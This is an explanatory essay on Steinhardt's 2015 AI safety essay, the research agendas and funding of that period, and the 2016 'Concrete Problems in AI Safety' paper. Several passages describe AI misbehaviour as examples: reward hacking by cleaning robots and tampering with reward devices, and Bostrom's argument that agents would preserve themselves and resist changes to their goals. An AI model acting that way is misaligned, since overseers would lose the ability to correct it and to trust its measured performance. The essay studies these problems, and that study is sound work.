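# Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 essay on AI safety and the problem lists that followed it

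## The field in mid-2015 and the terms the essay uses

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through design faults or deliberate misuse. On 24 June 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student in machine learning at Stanford University, published an essay on the subject, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, on his blog. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Steinhardt wrote mainly for other AI researchers, few of whom worked on safety at the time. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a much better-known list, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. Steinhardt was one of its six authors, who cited his essay as an inspiration.

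Steinhardt defined three terms at the start of the essay. "AI" is technology that can carry out tasks with little or no human guidance. "Advanced AI" performs substantially more complex and general tasks than systems in 2015 could, and "highly capable AI" outperforms humans in all or almost all domains.

### What already existed

Much of the discussion in 2015 went back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The charity evaluator GiveWell summarised the book's argument in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Bostrom argues that machine intelligence could advance quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, so the first system to do so might gain decisive power. Under his "orthogonality thesis", intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very capable system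 could have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. He adds that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and remove threats, and that humans could be both. In his best-known illustration, an AI given the job of maximising a factory's paperclip output converts the Earth into paperclips. GiveWell's staff thought the argument highly speculative, but plausible enough to prepare for.

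The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, had turned this kind of worry into a research plan, which it released on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

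Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before practice, and they took chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers could use the description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI hoped to provide a similar description for general intelligence. This led it to questions far from the daily work of a machine-learning laboratory, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

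A broader document appeared in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, had just held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and it then published an open letter together with *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted. The priorities range over labour markets, liability law and autonomous weapons as well as computer science. For the technical part the drafters used four headings:

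- Verification ("Did I build the system right?"): how to prove that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity ("Did I build the right system?"): how to keep a system from behaving badly even though it meets that specification.
- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating it.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful control once it is running.

The published version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reports more than 8,000 signatures on the letter. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, and the founders of DeepMind. But the letter asked for AI to be "robust and beneficial", which hardly anyone would oppose, and GiveWell was unsure how many signers thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching.

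Funding followed within days. On 15 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced that Elon Musk had given ten million dollars for a research programme run by FLI, mostly for technical work. FLI planned to spend about six million in a first round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 after its staff saw more good proposals than the budget could cover. A week after Steinhardt's essay, Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, named the 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 applicants, that would share about seven million dollars over three years.

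These sums were large for AI safety, though small for a scientific field. GiveWell put MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557 and the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget at about a million dollars. Applicants to FLI had asked for nearly a hundred million dollars in total. Open Philanthropy regarded the round as the first set of grants that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety. It noted that deep learning, which trains networks of many layers and was then at the front of AI research, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It also suspected that small budgets had put off some strong applicants.

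### Why a machine-learning student wrote to his colleagues

GiveWell found in August 2015 that very little of the work on these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many computer scientists thought the subject premature. The Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collected the views of researchers who took the risks seriously. It quotes one who wrote that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence".

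Steinhardt knew both camps. In October 2013 he went with Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell to argue with MIRI about its strategy. In February 2014 he joined GiveWell's interview with Stuart Russell, which GiveWell wrote up as *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). By August 2015 he was science advisor to the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015).

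Steinhardt had also thought about how to win over academics. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase of a January 2014 conversation between him and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. Steinhardt said he would start from the bad outcomes of poorly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. He would leave out the orthogonality thesis, which he disagreed with and thought unnecessary to the case. He thought researchers would join if they were shown a well-identified "next core difficulty", but not because they were told that an area mattered in the long run.

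Steinhardt wanted to break one very hard problem into a series of progressively harder ones, running from the systems of 2014 to those of a few decades later, and to work through them in order. Muehlhauser objected that a self-improving general AI is a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because nobody can repeatedly test it, switch it off and adjust it. Steinhardt himself acknowledged that work that helps with the easier problems might be "of an entirely different character" from the work that the harder ones need. Research on current systems reduces long-term risk only to the extent that its methods carry over to later systems, so much of the essay's argument depends on whether they do.

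MIRI (2014) also summarised the earlier meeting, with Steinhardt's positions in his own words. He and Amodei thought academics could take up a problem described in plain English, because they are trained to formalise problems themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow, expected to have to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before outsiders could take it up. They also disagreed about the danger. Yudkowsky described an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Steinhardt and Amodei found that whole class of failure implausible. Less than two years later, Steinhardt included an AI with too narrow a goal among the essay's catastrophic risks, so he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis.

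In the essay, Steinhardt called both MIRI's agenda and the FLI priorities large steps in the right direction without endorsing either, and asked to hear more from academics who knew machine learning. Several people on the safety side had read his drafts, including Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. GiveWell's August 2015 overview takes several points from the essay, some nearly word for word, so it should not count as independent support for the essay.

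### The machine-learning terms

In *supervised learning* people supply examples together with the right answers. To build a program that reads handwritten postcodes, engineers collect images of digits, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and label each with the correct digit, $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Training then adjusts the parameters of a function $f$ to make the average error small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

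Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the program's answer departs from the label. The program learns from the labels, without a written description of what a seven looks like. The trained function, with its final parameters, is called the *model*. Steinhardt also uses *weakly supervised learning* for cases in which the training signal is indirect, incomplete or partly wrong.

The *training distribution* is the mix of cases from which the training examples come, including how often each kind of case turns up. The *test distribution* is the mix on which people test or use the model. When the two are the same and the examples are independent of one another, statistics offers firm guarantees. Suppose the engineers want to know the finished reader's true error rate to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, tells them that it is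 enough to check

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

fresh images. For one percentage point and 99 per cent confidence that comes to about 26,500. Now let them sell the reader in a country where people put a bar through their sevens. The guarantee no longer applies, however many images they checked at home. A difference of this kind between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is *distributional shift*. The calculation above also concerns the easy case of one finished model. Russell and colleagues point out that guarantees about learning itself exist mostly for somewhat unrealistic settings, and that even there they require prohibitively large samples.

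Steinhardt and Yudkowsky had argued over this at a 2013 meeting whose transcript MIRI (2014) published. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee for one more draw from the same distribution. He did not trust ten thousand successful runs in simulation followed by a single run in the real world, because the last run comes from a different distribution. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that methods based on logical proof were unlikely to scale to human-level AI.

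*Reinforcement learning* does without the right answers. The system, usually called an agent, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and acts again. Training adjusts its behaviour to make the expected total reward large, commonly written as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A program that learns a video game by trying moves and watching the score is an example.

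The *objective*, or in reinforcement learning the *reward function*, is the quantity that training makes as large as possible. In 2015 designers nearly always wrote it by hand, and it may not match what they want. Russell and colleagues take an example from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner's objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the floor holds ten grams of dirt, cleaning it once earns ten grams, but the robot can keep earning ten more by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning it again. The objective should have measured how clean the floor is.

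Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case from a real experiment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. If a commuter takes the longer road along the river every evening, the method might infer that she values the view. She may equally be avoiding a junction she dislikes, and the observations alone do not settle which explanation is right. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for the problem in 2000, and three of FLI's 37 projects were about learning people's preferences from their behaviour.

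### How to judge what became of each problem

More than eleven years have passed since the essay, and each problem in it has had one of three outcomes or a mixture of them.

A problem became a *research program* if a line of work on it still has its own methods, tests, research groups and funding in 2025 and 2026. The evidence for this is recent results, benchmarks on which different groups compare their methods, and teams or grants with the problem as their stated purpose. Use in deployed systems strengthens the case. Shared tests deserve particular weight because, as Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in 2014, "People tend to work on what they can evaluate." A problem can qualify even if no one has solved it, and even if researchers didn't take it up because of the essay.

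A problem *stalled* if work on it began but has produced few recent results and is little used in deployed systems. Typical signs are a cluster of early papers with few later ones, methods shown only in small demonstrations, and developers who do not mention the approach when they describe how they build or test their models. This verdict is the easiest to get wrong, because it rests largely on not finding recent results or use, and the work may be continuing under a different name.

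In that case the problem was *absorbed*, meaning that researchers now pursue it under another name or as part of another line of work. Better evidence for this is a traceable connection, such as a later method that answers the same technical question, citations that lead back to the earlier work, or the same people moving from one to the other. Similar wording is poor evidence. Where only part of a problem was absorbed, the rest has to be judged separately.

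## What the 2015 essay argues

*Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* is about whether AI deserves the same care over safety that engineers give to other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it also deserves precautions beyond the usual ones. Steinhardt answered yes to the first question, even for the systems of 2015. He answered the second with a tentative yes, and only for the long run. A reader who doubts that AI will ever threaten humanity can still accept his first answer.

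Steinhardt thought AI would probably be good for humanity on balance and wrote that he did not mean to be alarmist. He wanted researchers to argue about which dangers were most likely, because without that discussion they could not design research to prevent them. He called the common objection that it is too early to worry "quite reasonable in the abstract", and answered it by describing particular risks and research projects.

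### Ordinary engineering

Engineers would like a system to be transparent, modular and robust, and to work under assumptions that they understand. Machine learning, Steinhardt wrote, had no very good methods for achieving any of this. He did not blame careless programming: open-source tools such as Torch and Caffe showed that many machine-learning researchers were good software engineers. The trouble lay in the trained models, which nobody writes line by line. He listed four defects in the essay:

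- Opaque: a model may have hundreds of thousands of parameters, so people struggle to see how it reaches a prediction. Practitioners usually went through its mistakes and looked for the input variables that most influenced each one, which took a lot of work even for a narrow system.
- Monolithic: the model is a single black box, without parts that an engineer can change separately.
- Fragile: when the data shift, performance can become arbitrarily bad. In Steinhardt's example a classifier with 92 per cent accuracy on one dataset fell to 58 per cent on a similar-looking one.
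- Poorly understood: researchers can expect a model to work on the distribution it learned from, but they have few practical ways to tell when it will work elsewhere.

Splitting a system into several smaller models does not necessarily help. Suppose one model crops the postcode out of a photographed envelope and a second reads the digits. If engineers improve the cropping, the second model receives slightly different images from the ones it was trained on, and the whole system may get worse. Steinhardt described this with the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which he borrowed from a 2014 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues.

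Steinhardt also distinguished opacity, which is how hard it is to see how the present system works inside, from poor understanding, which is how hard it is to predict what the system will do, especially in new situations. An engineer may have no idea how the postcode reader recognises a seven and still know its error rate on local mail. A rule simple enough to print on a card can still fail abroad in ways nobody predicted.

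Steinhardt expected little dispute about the defects. He complained that very few people worked on them compared with the number extending what AI could do, at a time when companies wanted to use it in more complex and safety-critical settings. Safety-critical use matters to the comparison with bridges, because a system that steers a car needs to be built as carefully as a bridge, while a film recommender that misjudges someone's taste hardly does.

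### Extraordinary engineering

Steinhardt's case for extra precautions starts from several ways AI could do great harm, each of which seemed to him "individually unlikely but not implausible". He argued for taking them seriously as a group because their total probability might be large, especially if there are further risks nobody has identified. He also argued that several "near-misses" in one technology might point to an underlying principle that makes AI dangerous.

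He counted only "global catastrophic" risks, those that "could affect a large fraction of the earth's population in a material way". An AI system that harms a few people creates a legal liability, he reasoned, but perhaps does not justify a major effort at precaution. This bar is high in the number of people affected and fairly low in what has to happen to them. Nobody has to die, so a worldwide wave of job losses clears it, and so does an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Five risks made the list:

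- Cyber-attacks: a small group uses AI to seize internet-connected devices, such as cars, and turn them into weapons.
- Autonomous weapons: governments or terrorists deploy cheap drones that are hard to detect, or a powerful autonomous system malfunctions.
- Mis-optimization: a highly capable AI gains a great deal of power, pursues too narrow a goal and harms people in the process.
- Unemployment: automation removes many jobs faster than governments can respond.
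- Opaque systems: people hand more and more decisions to systems they cannot follow, until they can no longer intervene.

Steinhardt put no probabilities on these, but invented ones show how the addition works. Suppose each of the five has a 3 per cent chance of happening this century. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.03)^5 \approx 0.141$$

or about 14 per cent, nearly five times the chance of any one of them. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the five always strike together or not at all, the chance is only 3 per cent, and if no two can ever coincide, it is 15. For risks with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and an unknown relation to one another, all that follows is

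$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on what "unlikely" means. If each of the five risks has a probability of 0.01 per cent, the total cannot exceed 0.05 per cent. Steinhardt's high bar for harm helps his argument, because a 0.05 per cent chance of seriously harming a billion people still means an expected half a million people seriously harmed. His appeal to unidentified risks is harder to use. Five more independent risks of 3 per cent each would raise the total from 14 to 26 per cent, but nobody can know how many unidentified risks there are, and allowing for them would inflate the estimate for any technology.

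Steinhardt's near-misses are weaker evidence than near-misses in aviation, where two aircraft actually came too close. His are mostly scenarios that people arrived at while looking for ways AI could go wrong, and a determined search would probably find several for electricity too. They would be stronger evidence if someone could name the principle behind them. A shared cause would also complicate adding up the risks, because it would make them more likely to occur together. For any given set of individual probabilities, that lowers the chance that at least one occurs, although finding such a cause might be a reason to raise each of those probabilities.

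Steinhardt then made a broader claim that needs none of the five. Eventually, he wrote, AI will outperform humans in essentially every domain, and he doubted that humanity would then keep direct causal influence over its future unless people took specific measures to ensure it. He did not expect that day soon. The claim takes up only a few sentences, and it needs more support than that, since owners, voters and courts routinely hold power over people more skilled than they are. Some of the support comes from his four reasons why AI may be harder to control than other things that engineers build:

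1. AI may be "agent-like". The range of things it could do is then much larger, and people's intuitions about how it will pursue a goal may fail them.
2. AI would presumably learn from experience and run much faster than a human mind. Its capabilities could therefore change too quickly for the usual trial and error.
3. AI will act in a much more open-ended domain. A bridge has a few tasks, such as not falling down, and engineers can cover them with well-understood properties such as tensile strength. Nobody has a similarly short list of properties that would make an AI safe.
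4. Machine learning makes it easy for an AI to acquire knowledge and hard for it to acquire values, because experience exposes false beliefs much more reliably than bad values.

On agency, Steinhardt pointed to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that advanced agents would pursue certain intermediate goals under almost any value system. Bostrom (2012) explained why in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It is also more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to resist attempts to change it. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it.

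The point about speed is in tension with Steinhardt's plan to work through progressively harder problems. It is a version of Muehlhauser's 2014 objection to that plan, and Steinhardt now included it in his own list. If trial and error stops working at some stage, researchers will need to have the methods ready before then, having tried them only on weaker systems.

The four reasons are also the closest the essay comes to the underlying principle that the near-misses might reveal. They apply directly to mis-optimization, and fairly well to opaque systems and malfunctioning weapons. They explain little about unemployment, which could result from systems that do exactly what their owners want, or about cyber-attacks, which people intend to be harmful.

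### Research to start at once

Steinhardt thought that researchers could make important progress in 2015 on at least five lines of work:

1. Value learning: design algorithms that learn values or goals, so that people do not have to write them by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning was one framework, and he wanted others.
2. Weakly supervised learning: find out when a method is guaranteed to recover something that it can observe only indirectly. Human values are a case of this, since people are often wrong about what they value and often act immorally.
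3. Formal specification and verification: state mathematically how a system should behave, then prove that it does. Steinhardt did not see how to write such a statement even for a program that transcribes speech.
4. Transparency: develop techniques that let people follow an AI's reasoning. He expected this to be hardest for systems that reach decisions through complex series of serial computations.
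5. Strategic assessment and planning: study concrete risks, look for ones that others have missed, and use thought experiments about advanced AI to find technical problems. He wanted AI researchers to share parts of this work with economists and with policy and security experts.

These projects do not cover every problem Steinhardt identified, though he did say the list was not exhaustive. Value learning and weakly supervised learning both address the difficulty of giving an AI good values, and transparency addresses opacity. Fragility has no project of its own, although Steinhardt supported his claim about it with the only accuracy figures in the essay and called research on the four defects "particularly impactful". No project deals directly with capabilities that change too fast for trial and error.

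Steinhardt responds to the objection that it is "too early to worry" by arguing that researchers already understood at least some of the risks reasonably well, that some of the harms would arrive in the medium term, and that reasonable research programmes were available, many of which would also make existing AI systems more usable.

The reply is convincing for cyber-attacks, automation and opaque trading systems, which all existed in 2015. The objection has more force against mis-optimization, which requires a highly capable AI, and Steinhardt himself thought such systems were well in the future. Bloggers and their readers debated the same objection that year using the analogy of Alan Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945. He might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, away from German spies, which would have been sensible advice but of little use against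 later hacking.

Steinhardt's best defence against the punch-card analogy is that the research promises short-term benefits. Better transparency or better value learning would be worth having even if it turned out not to help in the long run. This makes the research less of a gamble, but it also raises the question of why it needs a special appeal, since companies have their own reasons to want more usable systems. Steinhardt answered that any existing incentives had not been enough, since many of these lines of work seemed "under-researched relative to their potential societal value".

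### Other agendas and the orthogonality thesis

Steinhardt compared his programme with those of MIRI and FLI. He described MIRI as starting from simplified settings, for instance with unlimited computing power or an easily specified goal, and hoping to generalise later. He wanted such groups to explain publicly why their problems were worth working on, so that the best arguments could win.

MIRI offered an explanation of this kind in *MIRI's Approach*. It could tackle only part of the problem, so it specialised. One of its two main assumptions was that smarter-than-human AI would first appear as newly written software rather than as an emulation of a human brain. MIRI thought that someone would probably reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms before anyone emulated a whole brain. It also expected that any highly reliable system would need some components built from the ground up for safety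 and transparency. This explanation leaves open whether results from simplified settings would carry over to models that learn from data, which is the question that divided MIRI from Steinhardt.

Besides Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Soares, the people Steinhardt thanked for critiquing his arguments included Nick Beckstead and Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy; Paul Christiano, later one of his five co-authors on the 2016 paper; and Percy Liang, a machine-learning professor at Stanford. Most of them already worked on long-term AI risk or helped to fund such work, so few of the essay's first critics were the mainstream researchers it was written for.

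Steinhardt also credited earlier versions of his arguments and noted where he differed from them. He named I. J. Good as the first to argue, in 1965, that AI capabilities could improve rapidly. He cited Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could easily gain power from few initial resources, but noted that Yudkowsky's example assumed advanced biotechnology. He described the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "beliefs and values are independent of each other" and disagreed with it "in its strongest form", but did not explain what that form was.

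He shared the essay on LessWrong, a forum used by many people interested in AI risk, and a reader there objected to this description. The reader pointed out that Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence and final goals, not beliefs and values. The reader was right about the text. By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

The difference matters to anyone who thinks that certain moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them. They have to reject Steinhardt's version, because they think a belief can bring a value with it. They can still accept Bostrom's, because a machine might plan superbly without ever forming those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Steinhardt's wording is closer to David Hume's doctrine that no belief moves anyone to act without some desire than it is to Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom remarked that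 Hume's doctrine would support his thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it.

The word "independent" can also mislead. Armstrong had used it too, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, to describe final goals and intelligence levels. But readers can easily take it as a statistical claim that a system's intelligence is no guide at all to its goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the same problem with "orthogonal", which people often take to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, the thesis would imply that alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed, which is a much stronger claim than that a clever machine with bad goals is possible. Bostrom claimed only the possibility, with some caveats, and noted separately that this did not make any particular combination of intelligence and goals easy to build.

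A later LessWrong post, *The Obliqueness Thesis*, gives one argument against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a little for each swap until they run out of money. Very intelligent agents should therefore end up with more consistent preferences, so intelligence does constrain values. This argument rules out circular goals, but it doesn't rule out wanting as many paperclips as possible, because that goal is consistent.

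The misstatement barely weakens Steinhardt's argument. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, while Steinhardt's argument is about which minds machine learning is likely to produce, given that its methods teach facts more readily than values. He thought this approach would often lead to conclusions similar to Bostrom's, and a machine-learning researcher can check his argument against current methods without having to decide which minds are possible.

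### The dispute over arms races

The essay does not list competition between AI developers as a risk, but another LessWrong reader raised it. This reader thought a race seemed inevitable and expected developers to skimp on ethics and safety to be first to market or publication. Someone replied that a race might be a safeguard, because if several AIs of similar intelligence compete, none can easily outsmart all the others and take over. A third commenter, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argued that if progress is fast, the leading project gains a decisive advantage, so those behind may drop precautions to catch up. A sceptic called fast progress "a big assumption" and added that nobody wants extinction, no matter whose AI causes it.

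A commenter then suggested that a purely selfish person might value the loss from human extinction at about the same as the loss from their own death, roughly $10 million, while society would lose at least quadrillions of dollars. If such a person stood to gain $1 million by launching an AI, the launch would be worth it to them at any extinction risk below 10 per cent. If society stood to lose one quadrillion dollars and nobody else benefited, the launch would be worth it to society only at a risk below one in a billion.

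The sceptics answered that a lone egoist is unlikely to build a competitive AI, and that members of a large organisation care about their own lives and their families. The other side replied that even a large organisation suffers only a small part of the harm to society, and asked how many of a company's million employees would have a say in the launch. The sceptics also expected governments to regulate. They pointed to chemical and biological weapons, which small groups can build in principle but have rarely used, and then with little damage, because the work takes expertise and organisation.

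A game-theory model summarised in *AI arms race* supports the worried side. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each chooses its level of precaution. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But the model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, while the commenter who called a race a safeguard had in mind several AIs of similar ability at once. The disagreement therefore depends on how far the leader could pull ahead before the others caught up.

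## How the 2016 problem list follows and departs from the essay

Steinhardt and five co-authors released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on 21 June 2016, about a year after the essay. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Christiano was at Berkeley, Steinhardt was still at Stanford, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI credited the Google Brain researchers with leading the work.

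The paper covers only accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as cases where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system did unexpected harm. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank does not cause an accident in this sense, nor does a firm whose software replaces its clerks as planned. The definition therefore excludes cyber-attacks and unemployment, two of the essay's five catastrophic risks. It also excludes autonomous weapons, except when they malfunction.

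### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

If the designer writes down the wrong objective, even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. The objective can leave something out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room has no reason to steer around a vase, and breaking the vase is a *negative side effect*. The objective can also have a loophole. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera or cover the mess, which is *reward hacking*.

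Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to evaluate it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, and it could get this right by asking the staff about every object. The staff don't have time to answer every question, so the robot has to extrapolate from a few answers. The authors call the problem of getting good behaviour from such limited checking *scalable oversight*.

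Finally, a system may learn badly even when its objective is right. A robot still trying out mopping strategies might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, so it needs a way to explore safely. A robot that learned its job on a factory floor might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, where conditions differ from its training. Here the authors worried most about errors a system makes silently and with high confidence.

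These categories overlap. When people only have time to check a substitute for the real objective, such as whether any dirt is visible, the substitute is likely to leave things out and to have loopholes. Asking a human to approve each risky experiment would make exploration safer, but the limit would again be how much time people have.

The obvious way to limit side effects is to penalise change. The designer could subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the current state of the office, $s_i$, and its state at the start, $s_0$. But a robot with this objective would also resist changes that other people make, and might put back every cup that the staff pick up. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. The robot would then not be penalised for cups that the staff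 move, but "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops work while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the state, because a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that reward hacking has general causes and isn't just a series of individual designers' mistakes. One cause is Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once someone uses it as a target. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but if the reward depends on bleach use, the robot could earn more by pouring bleach down the drain. Another cause is that some physical device has to compute the reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it. The paper proposed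 about ten partial remedies, including capping the reward, combining several reward functions, and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them. It described a full solution as very hard.

### What the authors took from the essay

Amodei and colleagues cite the essay twice, first for the claim that unexpected harm can arise in almost any branch of engineering but may be particularly important to address in AI. Near the end, they cite it together with Christiano's blog *AI Control* and say that these informal writings "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". They don't say which parts, so these have to be inferred by comparing the two texts.

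The paper follows the essay most closely in its section on distributional change, which matches the essay's concern about fragile and poorly understood models. Steinhardt complained that researchers had few practical ways to tell when a model trained in one situation would work in another. The paper turns this into a technical problem in which a model learns from a distribution $p_0$, with plenty of labelled examples, and is then applied to a distribution $p^*$, with few labels or none. The model should often perform well on $p^*$ and should detect when it is performing badly.

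One approach is to reweight the training data so that they resemble the new data. Take the postcode reader again, and suppose that 1 per cent of the sevens in its training images have a bar, while half of those abroad do. The engineers can give each training image $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

so that each barred seven counts 50 times and each plain one about half. Among 1,000 training sevens, the ten barred ones then carry half the total weight, and a single misread image among those ten moves the estimated error rate by five percentage points. This is why the authors warn that the method becomes unreliable unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close. It also assumes that the same image means the same thing everywhere. Some Europeans write a one with a long upstroke, which an American might take for a seven. If the new customers do this, reweighting won't help, and without labels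 from abroad the engineers have no way to test the assumption.

The authors were therefore interested in methods that assume less. One of these, *unsupervised risk estimation*, aims to work out how often a model errs on data that nobody has labelled. In a simple version, three programs each decide whether a digit is a seven. Let $a_i$ be twice the accuracy of program $i$, minus one, and let $c_{ij}$ be the share of images on which programs $i$ and $j$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If the programs do better than chance, and their errors are independent of one another and of the true answer, then $c_{ij}=a_i a_j$ and

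$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose programs 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of images, 1 and 3 on 78 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 71 per cent. Then $a_1 = 0.8$, so the first program is right 90 per cent of the time. But if all three learned from the same images and all misread barred sevens, they will agree on wrong answers, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

This passage cites a 2016 paper on the method by Steinhardt and Percy Liang. The method also fits the essay's request for research on weakly supervised learning, which Steinhardt described as "guaranteed recovery of indirectly observed parameters under well-understood assumptions". A program's accuracy on unlabelled images is one such parameter. "Distant supervision", which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists as one route to scalable oversight, follows more obviously from that request. People supply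 general hints in place of labels, for instance by telling a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. But Steinhardt wanted weak supervision mainly because people are unreliable guides to their own values, while *Concrete Problems* proposes distant supervision to save people's time.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes up the essay's complaint about monolithic models under the name "machine learning with contracts". In ordinary software, a component has a contract specifying how it will behave, so programmers can use it without knowing its internals. Most trained models come with only one contract, which is that they work if the data they are used on have the same distribution as the training data. This condition is rarely true and difficult to check. The paper calls for weaker conditions that engineers could reason about more easily. It cites the 2014 paper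 by Sculley and colleagues from which Steinhardt had taken the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

| In the essay | In the 2016 paper | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile and poorly understood models | Section on distributional change | Close |
| Monolithic models | Passage on contracts | Close |
| Weakly supervised learning | Distant supervision; estimating errors without labels | Same methods, different purpose |
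| Mis-optimization | Side effects and reward hacking | Loose |
| Value learning | Scattered suggestions under three of the problems | No section of its own |
| Formal specification and verification | Contracts, and brief remarks on verification | Much reduced |
| Opaque models and transparency | One line under related problems | Mention only |
| Cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons | One line on "abuse" under related problems | Mention only |
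| Unemployment and policy planning | One line on "policy" under related problems | Mention only |
| Capabilities that change too fast for trial and error | Nothing comparable | None |
| Nothing comparable | Safe exploration | New in the paper |

Similar content does not prove borrowing, even in the closest rows. Amodei had come to distributional shift through his own work. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, he traced his interest in safety to speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speech in quiet surroundings and terribly on accents or noise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the speech example and leaves out the essay's example of a fragile classifier.

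The reference lists point the same way. Five of the essay's 20 references reappear among the paper's 170:

- Sculley and colleagues on the maintenance problems of machine learning
- Ng and Russell on inverse reinforcement learning
- the FLI research priorities
- *The Second Machine Age*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book on automation
- Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk

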